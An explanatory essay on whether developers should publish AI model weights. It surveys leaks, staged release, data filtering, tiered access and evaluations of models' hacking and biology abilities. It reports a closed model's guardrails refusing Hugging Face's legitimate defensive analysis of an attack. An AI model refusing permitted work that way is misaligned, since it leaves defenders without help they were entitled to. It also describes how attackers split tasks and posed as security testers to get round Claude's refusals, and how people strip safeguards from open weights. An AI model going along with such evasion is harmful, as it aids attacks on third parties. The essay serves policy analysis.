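The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network in the hardest such test it had devised. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models succeeded in every uninterrupted run, 23 in all, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error started the models further inside the network than intended, so the test did not measure whether they could break in from outside. The Institute also noted that a real attacker would face the developer's safeguards and monitoring as well as the target's own defences. If OpenAI published the weights,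 only the target's defences would remain.

### Weights for approved recipients: the LLaMA leak

Some researchers need a model's weights, for example to study how it works internally. A developer can give the weights to approved people under a contract. It can turn applicants down, but once recipients have the files, it sees only what they choose to report. It can ask them to install an update or delete their copies, and it can sue them if they break the contract.

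In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared them. Within weeks, programmers had a version running on ordinary laptops.

The leak did no known catastrophic damage, and that July Meta itself published the weights of a successor, Llama 2. But LLaMA was far less capable than today's best models, so its leak is weak evidence of how much harm a leak of Mythos would do. It does show that a single recipient can make restricted weights available to anyone, whereas a developer that offers its model as a service can close the account of a vetted user who breaks the rules.

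A possible alternative is a sandbox, a secure environment where researchers can examine the model in ways that the public cannot, but never receive a copy of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* recommends both sandboxes and verified downloads, and acknowledges that they require continuing money, monitoring and infrastructure.

### What changes once weights are public

Publishing weights is irreversible. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that there is no "undo" function if serious harm follows. The developer and other websites can remove their copies, but nobody can erase the files from every private computer. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, users do not have to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

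The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. A company can investigate an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests to its service, but someone who runs the weights on a private computer may leave no record. *Beyond the Binary* reports that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

Finally, anyone who can alter a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have deliberately altered to remove the safeguards. They include hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI delayed in 2025 for extra safety testing. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for an ordinary task.

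Legitimate users often welcome the developer's loss of control. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to a technology company, and the developer cannot raise the price, change how the model behaves or shut it down. Because the developer cannot withdraw the model, the hospital can rely on it, but a criminal can also keep using it.

### How weights differ from a blueprint

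Blueprints are of little use without people skilled enough to follow them, as A.Q. Khan's customers found with their centrifuge plans. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) cites research that identifies practical know-how, or tacit knowledge, as a major constraint on weapons programmes. An experienced scientist may recognize at once why an experiment has failed when a novice with the same written instructions cannot.

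A model can supply some of the missing skill by explaining instructions and suggesting what to try when something goes wrong. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices tried to answer biosecurity questions, some with several leading AI models and some with only internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. Answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, so the trial does not show that the novices could have made anything dangerous.

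When a task is done on a computer, a model can carry out the steps as well as describe them. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, the Astra models devised their own ways to attack the network, tested them and changed course when an approach failed. Someone with the weights of such a model would need much less skill to carry out an attack than someone with a written description of it. The difference is smaller in biology or nuclear engineering, where someone still has to obtain and handle the materials.

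### Weights with data and code

A few developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Publishing the weights already removes their power to monitor or withdraw the model. The data and code let outsiders trace the model's faults to the text it learned from and, if they can afford the computing power, build the model again.

*Beyond the Binary* warns that releasing a model's code and data can also help people who want to retrain it for harmful purposes. It cites EleutherAI, a research group known for this kind of openness, and says such projects typically have no formal release rules and do not systematically study threats. For the largest models, the cost of training limits the danger, because few criminals could afford to use the code and data. Smaller models lack this protection, but they are less capable.

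### GPT-2 and staged release

A developer can move from one degree of release to another over time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but declined to publish the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. At first it published only the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

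Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics took this as proof that the fears had been exaggerated. Supporters could reply that the staged release was meant to find out whether the fears were justified, and that a nine-month delay was a minor drawback.

The method had two limits that matter more for today's models. OpenAI could stop at any stage, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published. Watching people use a small model is also an unreliable guide to a larger one, which may have abilities the small one lacks. OpenAI also did not control the timetable alone. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

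A developer can learn more safely how people use the full model by first offering it as a service. It can fix problems as they appear and decide later whether to publish the weights. Seger and colleagues think developers should not publish highly capable models, "at least not initially". Some might become safe to publish later, as safeguards and society's defences improve.

### Filtering the training data

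The main attempt to make public weights safer starts before training. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so anyone who removes the refusals can access it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on the dangerous material.

The team built a filter with several stages. A fast check picked out documents containing terms linked to biological threats, and a more careful check by an AI classifier determined which of those to discard. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions that the team used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

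The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words), more than ten times as much as the existing safeguards in the comparison withstood.

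O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it might be if the model had a search tool. An attacker would have to find the missing documents, which is harder than asking a model that already knows their contents but not impossible. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had read.

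The method may also work better for some dangers than others. Knowledge about biological weapons is fairly specialized, so a model without it can still help most biologists. Hacking relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so if a developer filtered out everything useful for hacking, few programmers would want the model.

Later work has tried to make filtering more precise. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, without noticeably harming its useful abilities. Every filter misses some documents, so in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) Igor Shilov and colleagues steered what a model learned from suspect text into one set of weights and then deleted that set. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven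 times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method that erases knowledge after training. They too used small models, so nobody yet knows how well these techniques would work on models as large as Astra or Mythos.

*Beyond the Binary* lists other possible safeguards, including encryption that only authorized users can unlock and weights that resist alteration. It describes them as early-stage and technically demanding. None of them lets the developer see how people use a released model or withdraw it, so an undiscovered gap in a filter would remain in every copy.

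### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025, republished 2026) that the degree of release should depend on how safe a model has proved to be. Most models could remain open. A developer whose model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value could offer it to verified researchers or in a sandbox. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

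Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would run the tests and choose the form of release. The Centre suggests presenting the evidence as a safety case, a format the UK institute has helped to develop. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, such as that a model would not help a novice build a particular weapon, and supports it with test results and an argument connecting them to the claim.

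The plan does not specify the thresholds, which is the hardest part. The Centre notes that two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies and the RAND Corporation, differed greatly on the urgency of the danger, partly because they covered different kinds of AI. Institutes that relied on different experts could set very different limits. The institutes also have different priorities, and the Centre considered the American institute's future uncertain. Until governments make the standards binding, a developer that dislikes a test result can release its model anyway.

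The tier for verified researchers has the same weakness as Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, because the weights can leak. The Centre modelled this tier on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved scientists. But a leak from such a database mainly harms the patients in it, whereas a leak of weights would give everyone access to a dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote the Centre's report, accept that applying the idea to AI "would require careful new design". The sandbox avoids the risk of leaked weights, so it seems the better choice for the most dangerous models.

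*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes putting regulators in charge of the tiers instead of developers, and basing each person's access on their purpose, from learning to advanced research. This would reduce the conflict of interest that developers have when they sell access. But regulators would need considerable technical expertise, and people can lie about their purpose.

### Profiling attackers before release

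Zhang's proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University posted in August 2026, concerns the evidence for a release decision. Developers often test whether a model would help an attacker without saying what kind of attacker they mean. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found descriptions ranging from "low to medium resourced actors" to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers at all. The makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

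He proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The levels for money, for example, range from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone, with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and has been planning for months. This person already knows the science, so a test in which novices answer biology questions would not show how much the model could help such a person. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with advanced training plan and organize a project. A criminal gang with money and computer skills but little knowledge of its target would need a different test.

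Under this proposal, the developer would choose the profiles and publish them in its safety policy. An independent body would check that the tests matched the profiles, much as outside auditors check factories against quality standards, and would record the results in a public register. Someone would then notice if a developer tested its model against a weak hypothetical attacker and claimed it was safe against all attackers.

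The main weakness of Zhang's proposal is that it leaves the level of acceptable risk and the rules for staged release to future work. A developer could describe potential attackers perfectly, find that the model helps them and still publish it. Zhang also does not say who would run the audits or make reluctant developers accept them. Some of his levels rest on limited evidence. He based the levels for time partly on a database of 1,360 terrorism cases, for example, but only 272 of them had usable information about timing.

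Zhang acknowledges a more basic limit of testing by quoting the computer scientist David Krueger, who says that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limit matters most for public weights, because attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the tests. The microbiology graduate who had $1,000 and a basic knowledge of AI at release will still have the weights later, and may have better tools and more skilled partners.

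## Whether releasing weights helps attackers more than defenders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers such as James Zhang's microbiology graduate get them, and so do hospitals, security firms and vaccine researchers. The security case against release depends on which side gains more. It runs as follows:

1. The model gives attackers real help toward serious harm.
2. They could not get as much help from existing models, tools and published knowledge.
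3. Defenders gain less from the release than attackers do.
4. Release therefore adds to the overall risk.

Someone can accept this argument and still favour release, because the argument leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as cheaper software and easier research. Its premises also need separate evidence for each kind of harm, since a model that excels at finding software flaws may be of little use in a laboratory.

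### Whether models give attackers real help

Most tests of AI and biological weapons measure which questions people can answer on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

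Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

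Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

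The age of the models matters too. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models may well have made the result out of date, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

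Tests of computer-based work gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, did longer computing tasks. This seems to be the trial James Zhang cites, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

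The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models in this trial also dated from mid-2025. Together, the trials suggest that AI had by then removed much of the knowledge barrier but little of the practical skill barrier.

Hacking has no such practical barrier, since a model can do the work itself. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that the best AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success against a simulated company network also suggests this. For hacking, the first premise is therefore true of the best closed models, but how far it applies to open ones is disputed.

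### Marginal risk in six steps

A model that helps attackers may still add little risk if they can get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of open models. One of their examples was the use of a model to find software flaws automatically, which they analysed in early 2024 as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they would do. Here, anyone from a lone hacker to a government might use a model to search software for flaws to exploit.
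2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies ran the same tools on their own software, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything.
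4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, since a service cannot easily tell a defender's request from an attacker's.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Models were already improving the fuzzers that defenders used, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
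6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between the two sides.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these images much easier to produce, the images had already harmed people, and the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

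The answer depends heavily on what the release is compared with, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a release is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang breaks into 10 companies a year with existing tools. It could break into 13 by tricking a closed model into helping, and 15 with an open-weight model. The release adds five break-ins compared with a world without such models, but only two compared with a world in which the closed model is already on sale. If companies also prevent four break-ins by using the open model to repair their own software, the total falls to 11, which is one more than without such models but two fewer than with only the closed model.

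Parts of the 2024 example are now out of date. Models can now find new flaws, which weakens the fourth step's reassurance, and Astra's abilities cast doubt on the assumption that the balance would stay roughly the same. But the fifth step has gained support, because partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos to find a great many flaws before the public had access to the model.

### What tests of open-weight models have found

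OpenAI did one of the most thorough studies of marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, although attackers can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

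Even after this training, the model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was somewhat better at biology than other open models of the time, scoring about 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model on an outside organization's tests. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. In hacking, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field.

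OpenAI was judging its own product and tested for only two kinds of danger. But the study probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than rival open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training.

The hacking result did not last a year. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was significantly weaker than the most recent leading models. It was nonetheless the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, as these figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* show:

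| Test | GLM 5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

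The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending it, so the test exaggerates what Kimi K3 could do to a well-run company. The comparison with closed models understates how much Kimi K3 helps attackers, because the institutes measured the American models' full ability by switching off their system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. For a criminal whom those safeguards would stop, the relevant comparison is with GLM 5.2, which Kimi K3 clearly outperformed. The assessment did not cover biology, where there is less recent public evidence about open models.

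The gap between open and closed models also affects how long defenders have to prepare. In an earlier analysis, UK AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

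### Small steps that add up

Measuring each release only against the previous one can hide a large cumulative increase in capability. If every new open model is only 5 percent more capable than the best one already available, each developer can truthfully claim that its release adds little, yet after fifteen releases the best open model is about twice as capable as at the start. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

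Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest instead that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse a publication because someone else would soon publish the same thing. This avoids the problem of small steps. But the rule is demanding for a single company, which gives up the benefits of publishing whether or not its competitors do the same.

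Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Patches, vaccines and the offence-defence balance

The third premise is about the offence-defence balance, which is whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication is most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but could not have discovered it. With model weights, these are people who can run and adapt a model but cannot afford to train one.

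Much the same is true of defenders, but publication does them little good unless an effective remedy exists, enough people work on it, and it can be provided at a reasonable cost to everyone who is vulnerable.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. If a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser to its maker, the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most users' computers install it automatically. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers therefore normally publish the flaws they find, after giving the maker time to fix them.

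Biology is different because nobody can patch the human body. If a scientist publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need a new vaccine, and for some viruses they may never get one. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of work. Even a successful vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Publishing nuclear weapons technology favors attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against a bomb.

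Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often be closer to biology than to software, because people would use it to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can test their fakes against it until some get through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

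They were writing when the most controversial language model was GPT-2, which could not hack software. Now that models can find software flaws, the question applies again to computer security, the field where publication has the best record of helping defenders. A company that runs such a model on its own code can repair the flaws before an attacker finds them, and it knows better than an attacker how its systems work.

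But publishing a tool that finds flaws is different from publishing a single flaw. Someone who finds a single flaw usually warns the software's maker privately and allows time for a patch before publishing it. Someone who downloads a flaw-finding model can use it on thousands of programs at once without warning anybody. When flaws become easy to find, the hard part is repairing them and getting the repairs installed. A browser updates itself overnight, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot switch off and whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

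Timing may matter more than whether a model is permanently open or closed. If defenders get a capable model several months before everyone else, they can repair the most important systems first. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this. A head start helps much less against a biological threat, because a few extra months with a model would not produce a stock of vaccines for a virus that does not yet exist.

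The argument against release therefore has different weak points in biology and hacking. In biology, defenders are at a clear disadvantage, but there is little evidence that open models help novices with laboratory work. There is much better evidence that the models help attackers with hacking, but defenders can benefit from them too.

### What a closed developer can do about misuse

The best evidence for keeping weights private comes from cases in which a developer caught someone misusing its model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude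 did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated it for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have noticed. The case also gave other defenders a detailed description of how such attacks work.

However, Anthropic said it stopped the attackers only after they had broken into a small number of their targets. Nobody outside the company can check how many other attackers it missed, and the group was free to switch to an open model afterwards. Safeguards against misuse of biology also had gaps. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models. An open model adds less risk if a closed model's safeguards are easy to get round. Anthropic's newer safeguards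 against hacking seem stronger, judging by its own test of Claude Opus 5.5.

### Hugging Face turns to an open model

An attack on Hugging Face supports the case for openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, who leads its machine learning work, said this failed because the model's guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that the company turned to GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and that Jernite said it then contained the attack "very quickly".

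Kapoor and colleagues had described this problem in 2024. A closed service that blocks requests from both attackers and defenders protects victims from attackers who would have used it, but leaves victims without help against other attackers. The assumption that defenders will have better tools than attackers fails if the better tools block defenders' requests.

One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Hugging Face has a strong interest in open models because its business is sharing them. Vetted access could also solve the problem. Since October, Anthropic's Defense Access tier has covered the investigation of break-ins, so a company that had already joined might not need an open model. But a small business that has never considered joining such a programme will not have an approved account when it is attacked, whereas it can download an open model immediately.

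### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's response

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the signatories (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). American officials were then considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, whom they suspected of copying American technology. The letter asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (AsiaOne, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, 2026).

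In *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, Ergocun (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but thought prohibition was the wrong response. Their main security argument was that relying only on closed models creates single points of failure. Closed models can also be breached or misused, and outsiders may be unable to detect what has gone wrong. When weights are open, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

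The argument about single points of failure is a good one. If thousands of companies build on the same closed model, one flaw in it can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the flaws researchers found in widely used computer processors in 2018. The argument about outside scrutiny applies better to accidents than to misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to install a corrected version. The comparison with ordinary open-source software fails here because a software patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a patch to a model's safeguards is meant to restrain that person.

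Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that he denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. He proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. The letter had defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

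Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and many of the other signatories pay closed developers for access or compete with them. Anthropic sells that access, and limits on chips and distillation would protect its investment. AI Central counts more than 270 signatories within two weeks. They included OpenAI, which also sells closed models. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* says OpenAI signed "quietly". Its signature means the two sides do not divide simply into companies that publish weights and companies that sell access.

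Amodei's proposal for tests would probably affect open models more than closed ones, although it sounds neutral. Suppose that a closed model and an open one can both find serious flaws in power-grid software. The developer of the closed model can add monitoring and offer the ability only to vetted customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The developer of the open model can't do either once the weights are released, so it would have to remove the ability or withhold the weights. This is unequal treatment only if one thinks that the two releases carry the same risk.

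*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes that regulators evaluate and control particular high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. This would leave most open models alone, but it would be hard to apply to hacking, for the same reason that filtering the training data is hard.

### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, take a harder line than Amodei. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival states have all had reason to keep from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and developers to protect the weights of the most capable models from theft. They reject a hands-off policy, with no restrictions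 on developers, chips or models, because it would also arm terrorists.

Their argument depends on the offence-defence balance. They think attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in attacks on critical infrastructure, where operators can take years to install patches. If they are right about infrastructure, the comparison with web browsers is too optimistic for the systems that matter most. The argument requires only that some future model will be dangerous, not that today's open models are.

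Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, a column published a week after Kimi K3 appeared, agrees that today's Chinese open models do not seem able to do much damage and that later ones might. But it considers a ban unenforceable and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model. Preparation would be worthwhile even if restrictions worked, since they might only delay the spread of such models. It is more promising for software, where defenders can start repairs now, than for biology, where they may not know which virus to prepare for.

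Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's position is hard to apply because governments have not agreed on how capable a model must be before its weights need protection. A rule based on fear of what attackers might do with gpt-oss would have set the limit too low, blocking a release that the gpt-oss study suggests added little risk. But the need for a limit can become urgent quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's testers could not get an open model through a simulated network attack without hints, and by the following July Kimi K3, another open model, had completed one by itself.

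## Whether one developer's restraint keeps a capability out of reach

Developers who publish weights often say that holding back would be pointless because someone else would soon publish an equally capable model. This is true of a particular model only if a competitor reaches the same capability and chooses to publish its weights before the delay does much good. The competitor's model also has to be good at the task that worried the first developer, and the people who might misuse it have to be able to run it.

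### How far open models trail closed ones

The main evidence for the claim is the open-weight lag, the time it takes for a capability of the best closed model to appear in an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

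This test is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. By that stricter test, Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, had not caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, because it scored 151.6 and Gemini scored 153.5. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

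Epoch AI thinks even these figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't release all their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and that poor hosting could make those models look worse.

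The lag of four to seven months in hacking comes from a different method. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of open and closed models that perform alike. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that normally need ten years' experience in security. The open model GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months before GLM 5.2.

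UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. A model may also get stuck in one because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The earlier figure of a six to ten month lag comes from internal tests with no published results for individual models, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

Open models are also cheaper to use, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

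### Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 shows how much the lag can vary from one ability to another. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and began selling access the same day. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for coding website interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. It also scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that this was only three points below the best closed American model. Moonshot published the weights eleven days after the announcement.

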